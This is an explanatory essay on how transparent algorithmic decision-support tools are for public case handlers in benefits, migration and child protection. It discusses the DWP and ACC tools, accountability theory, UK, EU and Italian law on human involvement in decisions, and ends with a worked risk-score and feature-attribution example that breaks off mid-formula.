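# Transparency of decision-support systems for public case handlers who remain responsible for the decision

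## Case handlers, advisory tools and the meaning of accountability

Case handlers are public employees who decide individual cases, such as benefit claims, visa applications and child-protection referrals. A decision-support system is software that gives them a score, flag, ranking, recommendation, summary or draft about a case and leaves the decision to them. The affected person is the one whose claim, application or family the decision concerns. Authorities use these systems in welfare, tax, migration and child protection, usually because they have more cases than their staff can read closely. The law generally still treats the case handler as the one who decides, and has separate rules for solely automated decisions, in which no person had a meaningful part. Transparency means that case handlers, affected people and those who check the advice can find out what they need to know about the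 tool.

### One claim, from application to appeal

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on a low income. A claimant applies online with details of their rent, savings, earnings and household. The authority compares these details with records it already holds, a case handler resolves any mismatches, and the claimant receives a notice of the amount. A claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance. Payments are then made monthly, though the authority may check the claim again later. A claimant who disagrees with a decision can ask the authority to reconsider it, and then appeal to an independent tribunal.

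Software can be used at nearly all of these points, starting with the selection of claims that a person will see. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) traces a Dutch child benefit claim through this step. The municipality registers a birth, the Social Insurance Bank's computer prepares an application from the municipal record, and the parents check it. In 2014 the computer then decided 77 per cent of claims automatically. Civil servants decided the rest, some because the case had an international aspect and the database lacked the necessary data, others because the case had a fraud-risk tag. The tag was therefore a form of advice that civil servants received before they read the file.

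Scoring works on a similar principle. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a machine-learning model over requests for Universal Credit advances. It told MPs in December 2025 that over three years agents had reviewed and rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high-risk, for a direct saving of less than £5 million. The 7,000 excludes flagged requests that agents approved, so nobody can work out from that number alone how often the model is right.

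A flag can also reopen a claim already in payment. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes the UK version of this check, which is meant to establish whether people are getting the correct amount. A case "at risk of being incorrect" may involve overpayment, underpayment or fraud. In November 2026 the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff to make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier it had stated, in a written answer published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine-learning models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. The two statements are compatible, but this depends largely on the word "directly", since a model may choose a claim that a person then reviews and decides whether to refer.

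Other tools work on the text of the file. Language models can summarise a long record before the case handler reads it, as they do for the UK Home Office in asylum cases. PYMNTS's *UK Home Office Scrutinized For AI Use in Asylum Cases* (2026) reported that the Home Office faces a possible investigation into its use of AI in these cases. Language models can also draft the decision letter. A cruder form of machine drafting existed long before them. In the Dutch agencies that Zouridis and colleagues describe, the reasons in decision letters had already become standard blocks of text.

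### Four kinds of tool

How much anyone can learn about a piece of advice depends heavily on how the software produced it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) groups systems by what they allow officials, citizens and auditors to do. Four of its categories cover advice to case handlers. A fifth covers agentic systems, which go beyond advice by taking actions of their own over many steps.

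In hand-coded systems such as Florida's ACCESS and California's CalWIN, which determine eligibility for public benefits, programmers write the rules themselves. Anyone with the code can trace a result to the rule behind it. When these systems failed, it was usually because somebody had coded a rule wrongly or the software had distorted a policy. Rules that people can read can still do harm. Thousands of them may interact in ways that no one can follow, and a rule that refuses benefit after six continuous months of unemployment may disadvantage women on maternity leave even though it does not mention sex.

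In a glass-box system, the rules come from data, but experts can read them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each recorded fact about a family by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A statistical procedure derived the weights from past child-welfare records. An auditor can list the weights and see which facts raise a score, but cannot tell from the list alone whether the past records were a fair guide.

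Black-box systems also learn from data, but even experts cannot read what they have learned. A deep neural network's output depends on a very large number of weights at once, and no single weight has a meaning that an auditor could check. The French tax authorities use object recognition, a typical task for such networks, to find undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs and suggest which properties officials should check. If the software mistakes a solar panel for a pool, as it reportedly has, auditors cannot trace the error to a faulty rule. They have to run test cases through such a system and study the results, and any explanation of a single result is an approximation made afterwards.

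Language models share this opacity, and the authority has less of a role in making them. An outside company trains the model on general text, and the authority adapts it with written instructions, or prompts. Because the authority mostly cannot inspect the model, it may be tempted to rely on the company's general test results instead of testing the model on its own cases. New York City released its MyCity chatbot to business owners without enough local testing, and the chatbot wrongly suggested that employers could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model will also produce a fluent explanation of its output on request, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the explanation may not reflect the real basis of the result.

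New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which pays weekly compensation to people who cannot work after an injury, uses a language model to scan case handlers' files. Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, reconstructed from internal documents how the tool, called HICO, works. It runs on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and scans medical notes, imaging, correspondence with health providers and transcripts of conversations between injured people and their case handlers. In a trial that began in October 2025, the model classed each claim as "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess". Case handlers received "suspend" claims as high-priority tasks to review within 72 hours, and the claims could then go to a clinical adviser.

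### From street level to system level

Much of the power over a claim like this lies with people who never see it. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky placed that power with the officials who deal with citizens directly. He argued that they are in effect policy makers, because rules never fit every case and someone has to decide the cases left over. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described how computers had moved this discretion away from them.

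Bovens and Zouridis use the Dutch student grant as their main example. In the early years, officers knew their students, telephoned them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They also gave young women less than young men, on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store data and print decisions, and each automated step required the agency to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s the agency was a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officers could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. Officers were still formally responsible for the assessment, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, "they merely pressed a button". After a new statute in 1986, the computer made the decisions alone, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.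 Ten years later, the agency was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff build and maintain systems and handle hardly any individual cases.

Discretion remained, because a designer has to choose a meaning for a vague statutory term before a computer can apply it, and that choice then governs every case. An administrative court rejected one such choice, about students' travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis do not miss the old arrangement, in which a head of department could see a student arrive by car and conclude that he needed no grant. They cite research that found the legal quality of decisions rises considerably with full support from expert systems. Their argument concerns large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and it fits policing or social work less well. Zouridis and colleagues review later studies in which some front-line officials kept their discretion but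 hid it, for instance in how they entered the facts.

ACC's trial is a recent example of designers' discretion. The corporation tested three versions of HICO with different selection criteria and prompts. It gave up the first, which flagged roughly 80 per cent of claims for possible suspension and, according to human checks, produced false positives. The second flagged far fewer. ACC settled on the third, which flagged about half and which it considered more "balanced". This design choice largely determined how many injured people would have their claims reopened, and ACC made it before any case handler had a file to judge.

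### What accountability requires

In ordinary speech, calling an official accountable is a compliment. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which is this ordinary sense, from accountability as a mechanism through which someone can call the official to account. The mechanism is the more useful idea here because one can check whether it exists.

In the standard definition, from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, accountability is a relationship between two parties. One of them, the actor, must explain and justify what it has done. The other, the forum, can question the actor and judge its answers, and consequences for the actor may follow. A press release does not meet this definition because it addresses no particular forum, and neither does an explanation that the actor was free to withhold, because the actor had no obligation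 to give it. The consequences only have to be possible, and Bovens prefers that word to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often gets results without the power to punish.

Suppose ACC stops the weekly payments of a worker with a sprained back. The actor is the case handler or ACC, and the forum is whoever reviews the decision if the worker challenges it. The case handler has to explain why the covered injury no longer accounts for the worker's incapacity. The reviewer can ask which medical evidence supports that explanation and whether anyone examined the worker, and can then uphold or overturn the decision. If the reviewer overturns it, payments resume. HICO is not an actor in this relationship because it has no obligations and faces no consequences from the review, so a person has to explain the tool's part in the decision.

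It can be hard to find someone who can answer a reviewer's questions about a public decision, because so many people contribute to it that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Here, these people include the case handler, the clinical adviser, the staff who wrote the prompts and the company that trained the model. Courts often hold the organisation to account as a whole, so they do not have to work out each person's share. This also makes it less likely that the human operator nearest to the outcome takes the blame. But the organisation still has to find someone who can answer the reviewer's questions.

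Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, since information can appear on a website without any forum examining it. Whether disclosure helps depends on who receives it and what they have to decide.

### Four audiences

To judge whether to rely on the advice in the case at hand, a case handler needs to know the tool's purpose, the information it lacked, its error rate in similar cases and the kinds of case on which nobody has tested it. Source code would be of little use for this. HICO's trial covered people who had received weekly compensation for 70 to 365 days, whereas the live tool takes in people from day 50. The trial therefore did not examine flags on claims in their eighth week. Before acting on a flag, it would also help the case handler to know that ACC analysed the trial and found that the tool behaved fairly across gender, age and ethnicity, but warned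 that numbers in some age bands were too low for certainty.

People affected by a decision need to know why it was made and how to challenge it, and they cannot learn either from a general description of the model. They need reasons that refer to the facts of their own case, the evidence behind those reasons, and notice that a tool played a part. Warren Forster, a lawyer and researcher who advocates for ACC claimants, told Bradley that thousands of people may not know of AI's role in their suspension.

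A reviewer, such as a tribunal, court, ombudsman or auditor, has to determine whether the decision was lawful. To do this, the reviewer needs records of the tool's output, what the case handler saw and did with it, and the version and prompts in use on the day of the decision. ACC redacted the prompts from the documents it released, citing the need to prevent "improper gain or improper advantage". That concern is reasonable if the readers include people who might tailor a claim to the prompt, but it is much less of a reason to withhold the prompts from a reviewer who can read them in confidence.

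The public and its elected representatives have a different question, whether the authority should use the tool at all. To answer it, they need information about aims, costs, error rates and outcomes more than individual explanations. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports a figure of 2,100 flagged claims from ACC's deputy chief executive, Michael Frampton. Half of these claims saw no change. In the other half, ACC increased, modified or suspended entitlements, but Frampton could not say how many claims fell into each group. Over the same period, public attention had focused on suspension letters, which rose from 26,305 in 2024 to 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. HICO can explain very little of that rise, since even if every changed claim ended in suspension, the total would be about 1,050. ACC also sends these letters for other reasons,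 such as an expired medical certificate. The missing breakdown matters more, because without it nobody outside ACC can tell whether the tool leads mainly to corrections or to suspensions.

### The person who signs

Authorities tend to answer criticism of these tools by saying that people make the decisions. ACC and DWP have both done so. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that officials responsible for US veterans' benefits told Congress something similar in July 2026, while Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some employees had reported incorrect information from the claims technology. This assurance identifies who signs the decision, but not how much that person knows about the advice.

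After the trial, ACC identified a risk that it had not clearly explained to staff how the tool was used. ACC maintains that HICO makes no recommendations and that any recommendation to suspend is the case handler's own, yet in the trial a claim reached the case handler because the model had classed it as "suspend". Staff who referred a claim to a clinical adviser were instructed to explain why they thought the incapacity was *not* related to the covered injury. Advisers recommended suspension in 23.5 per cent of the claims that came through HICO, compared with about 15 per cent of those that staff had found by hand. The model may have been better at finding claims that should end, or the flag and the wording of the referral may have made advisers readier to agree. The two rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a case handler with one file and a 72-hour deadline has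 too little information and time to do so.

One agency's documents are not enough to establish how common this is, but the division of labour behind it is ordinary. The vendor knows how it trained the model. The project team knows the prompts, the discarded versions and the false positives, and senior managers know what they hoped the tool would achieve. The case handler may know none of this but has to give the injured worker a reason for the decision.

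## How the law keeps the decision with the case handler

Most of the rules that assign public decisions to a person are older than the software that now advises that person. Under English administrative law, the official who holds a power must actually exercise it and must know enough to do so. Data protection law restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Italy and the EU have more recently added rules specifically about AI. All of these rules affect what the case handler must know about the software's advice, but they set different standards, so a decision may comply with one and breach another.

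### Delegation and fettered discretion

When a statute gives a decision to a particular person, that person may not pass it to someone else. Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains in the lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025) that officials could otherwise shed a responsibility that properly belongs to them. Ministers are a partial exception. Since the *Carltona* case of 1943, courts have let civil servants decide in a minister's name, because no minister could personally take all of a department's decisions. Sales warns against assuming that this exception covers software, or that a statute permitting delegation to a person also permits delegation to a machine.

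Even when software only advises and the official keeps the power to decide, the official can give the decision away without any formal act. Sales cites a Home Secretary who merely acted as a "rubber stamp" on the advice of others. But he accepts that legal authority may not be a significant issue where an "active human decision-taker" uses AI as an aid.

The rule against fettering discretion forbids officials who have a choice from closing their minds to it in advance. In *British Oxygen*, a leading case from 1970, the government had a policy against giving investment grants for items costing less than £25. It applied the policy to a company that had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the refusal because an authority may adopt a general policy as long as it is willing to listen to an applicant with something new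 to say.

Deference to an adviser can breach both rules at once, as it did in *Lavender* (1970), another case that Sales cites. A company wanted to extract gravel from farmland, and the housing minister had to decide its planning appeal. He dismissed it because his policy was to refuse such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the decision because the housing minister had closed his mind to the merits of the appeal and had in effect left the decision to the agriculture minister, who had no power to make it.

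Suppose a benefits office refuses every claim that a tool scores above a certain number. The people who built the tool have in effect decided these claims, and nothing a claimant tells the case handler can change the result. A court could reach the same conclusion even if it found no written instruction to follow the score, if case handlers were free to depart from it but never considered doing so. Sales's immediate concern is that such unthinking reliance may become common.

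He still sees a role for these tools in discretionary decisions. Courts increasingly accept that a consistently applied policy, with room for exceptions, is good administration, and software can help with consistency. He suggests using AI for triage, with "red flags" that send a case to a person for closer study. Decisions made with a tool's advice could then be lawful if the human can show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. The last condition is hard to meet for someone who has read only a machine's summary of the file.

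Sales also says a court should expect the human to have considered whether the tool's inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, and how accurate the tool is in live use, as opposed to in a trial. The human should also have weighed the facts that the tool did not take into account, and how uncertain it is whether the inputs cause the predicted outcome or merely accompany it. A case handler can find the missing facts in the file, but the other three matters require information that the project team or the vendor normally holds. These expectations come from a lecture and do not bind any court, but they show how much a senior judge thinks a case handler might have to know.

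### The duty to inquire

English law already has a doctrine about officials who decide without enough information. It comes from *Tameside*, a case reported in 1977. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes the facts of the case before applying the doctrine to AI. A local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, which take pupils of all abilities. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State concluded that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

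Lord Diplock first asked whether the Secretary of State had put the right question to himself. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether the selection procedure was satisfactory. Lord Diplock then asked whether the Secretary of State had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He had not, because he knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

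The High Court explained the limit of this duty in *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III. What to look into, and how far, is mainly up to the authority. The court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, which is a form of the rationality test known as the *Wednesbury* standard. The missing information must be so central that deciding without it was irrational. A claimant does not win just by showing that more inquiry would have been sensible. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that the wider the authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information.

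Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry covers the tool as well as the facts of the case. The authority has to ask whether the tool is reliable and suitable for the decision. How much it has to ask depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the tool.

A homelessness application shows what Huq's approach could add. English councils owe their main housing duty only to applicants in certain groups, including people who are vulnerable because of, for example, mental illness. A council's software, trained on past decisions, might estimate vulnerability from the application form and give a man with severe depression a low rating. On the traditional approach, a court would ask whether the housing officer had obtained his medical records. On Huq's approach, it could also ask what the rating means. If the rating reflects how officers treated similar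 applicants in the past, it doesn't measure whether this man is vulnerable, which is the statutory test. That would be a problem of suitability, similar to the first mistake Lord Diplock looked for. If nobody has tested the software on applicants with mental illness, the problem is reliability.

An applicant who loses can ask for a review, in which an officer must reconsider the case actively and independently. If that officer consults the same software and accepts the same rating, the applicant does not get a second opinion. Local Government Lawyer's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law* warns that leaving substantive parts of the officer's judgment to AI would undermine this safeguard.

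An authority cannot establish that a system is reliable by asking the vendor for a single accuracy figure. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, uses the example of a made-up system that has to pick out the 14 pictures of suns in a set of 23. The system is right about 4 of the 7 pictures it picks, finds 4 of the 14 suns, and classifies 10 of all 23 pictures correctly. Which of these numbers matters most depends on which mistake does more harm. If the council's system misses a vulnerable applicant, that person may end up sleeping on the street, while wrongly flagging someone as vulnerable may lead to an unnecessary medical report.

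### Does the standard need to be stricter?

The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is enough. In the 2025 edition of his textbook, as Huq reports, Craig wants courts to expect more inquiry from an authority when AI plays a large part in its decision. Alternatively, he suggests that courts review a decision more closely where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can address this concern, because what a rational authority needs to know depends on the circumstances. Information about a tool may become central once officials rely on it substantially. The authority then has to inquire further, but the threshold for a court to intervene remains the same.

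Past cases give Huq some support, because the duty has had more practical effect than its reputation suggests. According to *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, claimants have used it successfully in cases about planning, homelessness, asylum housing and tax, and courts vary the intensity of *Wednesbury* review with the context.

The two positions would differ if a council bought a tool, read the vendor's test results, and never tested the tool on its own applicants. Most people would call a local test sensible, but under *Plantagenet Alliance* that is not enough to show that the council acted irrationally. The council could argue that a reasonable authority might have trusted the vendor. A challenger relying on Huq would have to persuade the court that the local test was central to a rational decision, whereas a court following Craig could demand more from the council without first finding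 it irrational. Huq's approach is easier for judges to adopt because it doesn't require changing the law, but it gives more leeway to an authority that was careless without being irrational.

Both routes also depend on the applicant finding out what the authority knew. Sales points out that courts in judicial review do not ordinarily order disclosure of documents, but rely on the authority's duty of candour, which obliges it to explain the relevant facts fully. An applicant who does not know that a tool was involved is unlikely to bring the claim.

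The duty to inquire does not necessarily give the case handler this knowledge either. The duty falls on the authority, which could reasonably commission one good evaluation instead of asking hundreds of case handlers to investigate the same software. But the evaluation helps the applicant only if its findings reach the case handler. For example, if a council knows its tool is weak on mental illness, the inquiry is wasted unless the council tells its housing officers.

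### When a score counts as the decision

Data protection law starts from the person whose data an organisation uses. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces its restriction on automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed human behaviour solely on automated processing. Today, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on a person, such as refusing them a social benefit, or affect them in a similarly significant way.

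Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Public authorities can rarely rely on consent. Williams cites a GDPR recital under which people are unlikely to consent freely when the other party is a public authority, and concludes that an authority needs specific legislation with safeguards. European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. They also insisted in 2017 that human involvement must be more than a token, so Article 22 still applies if a person approves every score.

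The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only general information and argued that it supplied scores while its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could deny making a decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. A case handler with a vendor's risk score may be in much the same position as that lender.

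It is less clear how far the ruling applies to public authorities. SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, whereas a tax or benefits authority often does both the scoring and the deciding itself. A flag may also only select a claim for checking. The Dutch government faced this problem in 2024, when the state's own lawyer advised it about tools that select tax returns and benefit claims. It then asked the Dutch data protection authority how Article 22 applied to these tools, and the regulator replied that October in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). In March 2025, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025) addressed a member of parliament's question about whether the EU Court's reading was stricter than the regulator's. In August 2025, 20 months after the SCHUFA ruling,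 the regulator urgently asked the tax authority for a plan to check its selection tools against Article 22, in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

Breaching Article 22 can lead to large fines. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch regulator imposed this fine because Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, and had not told drivers enough about it. Uber has appealed. Fines like this give organisations a strong reason to put a person into the process, so the law has to define when that person makes a difference.

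### The UK rules and the gap they leave

The UK kept Article 22 after it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions without human involvement, provided that they follow the safeguards in Article 22C. These require them to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

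A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Under Article 22B, an organisation may use such data in a solely automated decision only if the person has given explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Many benefit claims depend on medical evidence. An authority that wrongly believes its case handlers are meaningfully involved in deciding these claims may therefore be automating decisions it has no right to automate, which is more serious than omitting a notice.

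Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, produced the decision. SCHUFA came after the UK left the EU and does not bind UK courts, but this requirement may lead them to ask a similar question about how much the score contributed.

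If software refuses a benefit claim without human involvement, Article 22C entitles the claimant to information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. A case handler may instead refuse the claim after seeing a high risk score, reading the file and agreeing with the score. If this counts as meaningful involvement, the claimant gets none of these safeguards, even if the case handler would have approved the claim without the score. Huq identifies this gap and proposes the duty to inquire as a way for public law to cover part of it.

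The second claimant still has some protection. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), by a London public-technology body and a law firm, notes that decisions outside Article 22 will in many cases still be subject to duties of human review and transparency, under wider data protection law or public-sector rules. He may also have an ordinary right of appeal. He mainly loses the notice that would prompt him to ask about the tool. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and called the UK's legal landscape "patchy and confused". A legislature can avoid the problem by regulating systems that influence decisions, whether they assist officials or replace them, as Canada's federal directive does.

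Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. They could use this power to rule out quick approvals of a score, or to treat a light check as sufficient. The Act already contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions do not count as entirely automated if the process gives a human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, even if that person never intervenes. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, took on a project about public-sector automated decisions in its 2025 programme.

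### What regulators mean by "meaningful"

Until ministers or courts settle the matter, the most detailed UK definition comes from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March 2026, the human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can really affect the outcome
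- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The ICO expects the human to meet these criteria in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases that nobody checks have no human involvement. The review has to come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record what the person did. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. Under this approach, the system-level designers who have gained so much discretion over claims cannot serve as the human reviewer for any individual claim.

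The training criterion may be the hardest to meet. In ACC's trial in New Zealand, which UK law does not cover, case handlers could change the outcome of each flagged claim but may not have had a clear explanation of the tool. Under the ICO's criteria, being able to change an outcome does not make up for a poor understanding of the tool's advice.

One of the ICO's own examples is more lenient. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, and few people would disagree. But a manager can check a record of arrival times in a minute, while nobody can check a prediction of fraud that way, so the example offers little help to a case handler who has to review one.

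The Dutch regulator's guidance of July 2025, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. The ICO's list does not spell out this requirement. A case handler who only rereads the data the tool used may well reach the same answer as the tool, but also telephoning the claimant may reveal why her income doubled for a month.

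Regulators have some evidence that organisations overestimate their staff's involvement in decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* describes the ICO's finding that many employers called their recruitment tools decision support, although staff often had no meaningful involvement in practice. The finding covers employers, not public authorities, and gives no rate for either. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers more generally to inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement.

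The guidance is not yet final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance was intended to inform a statutory code of practice. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced that a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026. In mid-November the Commission still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. Authorities therefore have to train case handlers to a standard that may still change.

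### Italy's solely responsible official

Italy's courts developed their rules in cases about teachers. The education ministry had used software to assign newly hired teachers to posts, and some ended up in provinces far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that authorities could automate large, standardised procedures like this one, but required them to make the algorithm's rule understandable to the people affected and to the judge. In December it added that someone in the procedure had to be able to check the automated result and confirm or refute it.

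These rulings were about automated allocation, but they also set a useful test for decisions made with software advice. A person controls a decision only if they can refute the software's result as well as confirm it. To refute it, they need some knowledge of how the software reached the result and the power to replace it.

Article 14 of Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, allows public administrations to use AI only to support their decisions. The person who uses it remains solely responsible for the decision or procedure. Administrations must let affected people know how the AI works and keep its use traceable. They must also take technical, organisational and training measures so that staff can use AI responsibly.

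An Italian claimant therefore does not have to show that the official's involvement was meaningless before the transparency duties apply, which is an advantage over the UK's Article 22C. The Italian rule on responsibility is less clearly an improvement. It prevents officials from blaming the software, but it also makes them answer for a score that perhaps only the vendor can explain. Its fairness depends largely on whether the administration provides the training and information that the Italian article calls for.

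### High-risk tools under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies tools by their use, and its Annex III lists the high-risk uses. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. In migration, it covers certain risk assessments and systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. In law enforcement, it includes tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will offend.

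The list does not mention child-protection scores, so a tool like Allegheny County's would be covered only if it fell under a broader heading, such as access to essential services. According to a recital, tools for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities do not belong in the law-enforcement category. A model that selects tax returns for checking may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even though a similar model for benefit claims does not.

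Article 6 exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a human has already completed, checks for deviations from earlier decisions, and preparatory tasks. Software that translates an applicant's documents or indexes a file would often qualify. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies and has to document that assessment.

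The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, so a profiling system with a listed use is always high-risk, even if its task seems preparatory. A fraud score for a benefit claimant is almost by definition profiling, since it uses personal data to predict behaviour. An authority could not avoid the rules by arguing that the score only determines which file a case handler opens first. A tool that summarises asylum files is harder to classify. It would probably be profiling if it evaluated the applicant's credibility as well as shortening the text.

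The EU AI Act applies to a system's advice because the advice may affect the decision, even when a person signs that decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine despite signs that it is wrong), and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires the public body using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation.

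Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. A system already in service by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

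## What a case handler can know about a risk score

Under the EU AI Act, the person who oversees a high-risk tool is expected to interpret its output correctly. A fraud-risk tool may give the case handler a single number, or only send them a claim for review without showing a score. A model small enough to calculate by hand shows what information such a number contains and what the case handler has to find out elsewhere.

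### A score worked out by hand

Suppose a benefits office wants to find claims that contain errors, whether honest or fraudulent. Its analysts take old claims that staff have already checked and fit a logistic regression, the type of formula behind the Allegheny child-protection score. The formula uses three facts: how often the claimant changed address in the past year, how often the claimant reported a change of circumstances late, and whether the claimant is self-employed (1 for yes, 0 for no). The weighted sum, which starts from −4, is:

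z = −4 + 0.9 × (address changes) + 0.5 × (late reports) + 1.2 × (self-employed)

The logistic function then converts z, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718

For a self-employed claimant with two address changes and one late report, z is −4 + 1.8 + 0.5 + 1.2 = −0.5. The probability is about 38 per cent.

If the model is well calibrated, about 38 in every 100 claims with this score contain an error. The case handler cannot tell from the score whether this claim is one of the 38. The score does not measure dishonesty either, because the analysts counted honest mistakes as errors.

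### Dividing the score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's score among the inputs that raised or lowered it compared with a baseline, here the average claimant. In this office the average claimant has 0.5 address changes and 0.4 late reports, and one claimant in ten is self-employed, which gives an average of 0.1. Those values produce a z of −3.23, or a risk of about 4 per cent. Because the formula adds up its weighted inputs, each input's attribution is its weight multiplied by the claimant's distance from the average.

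| Input | This claimant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Late reports | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Self-employed | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.08 |

The attributions add up to 2.73, the difference between −3.23 and −0.5. Address changes contributed most, although self-employment has the larger weight.

In most models the effect of one input depends on the others, so this shortcut fails. Many attribution methods then use the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share a group's winnings among its members. The attribution of input i is:

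φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

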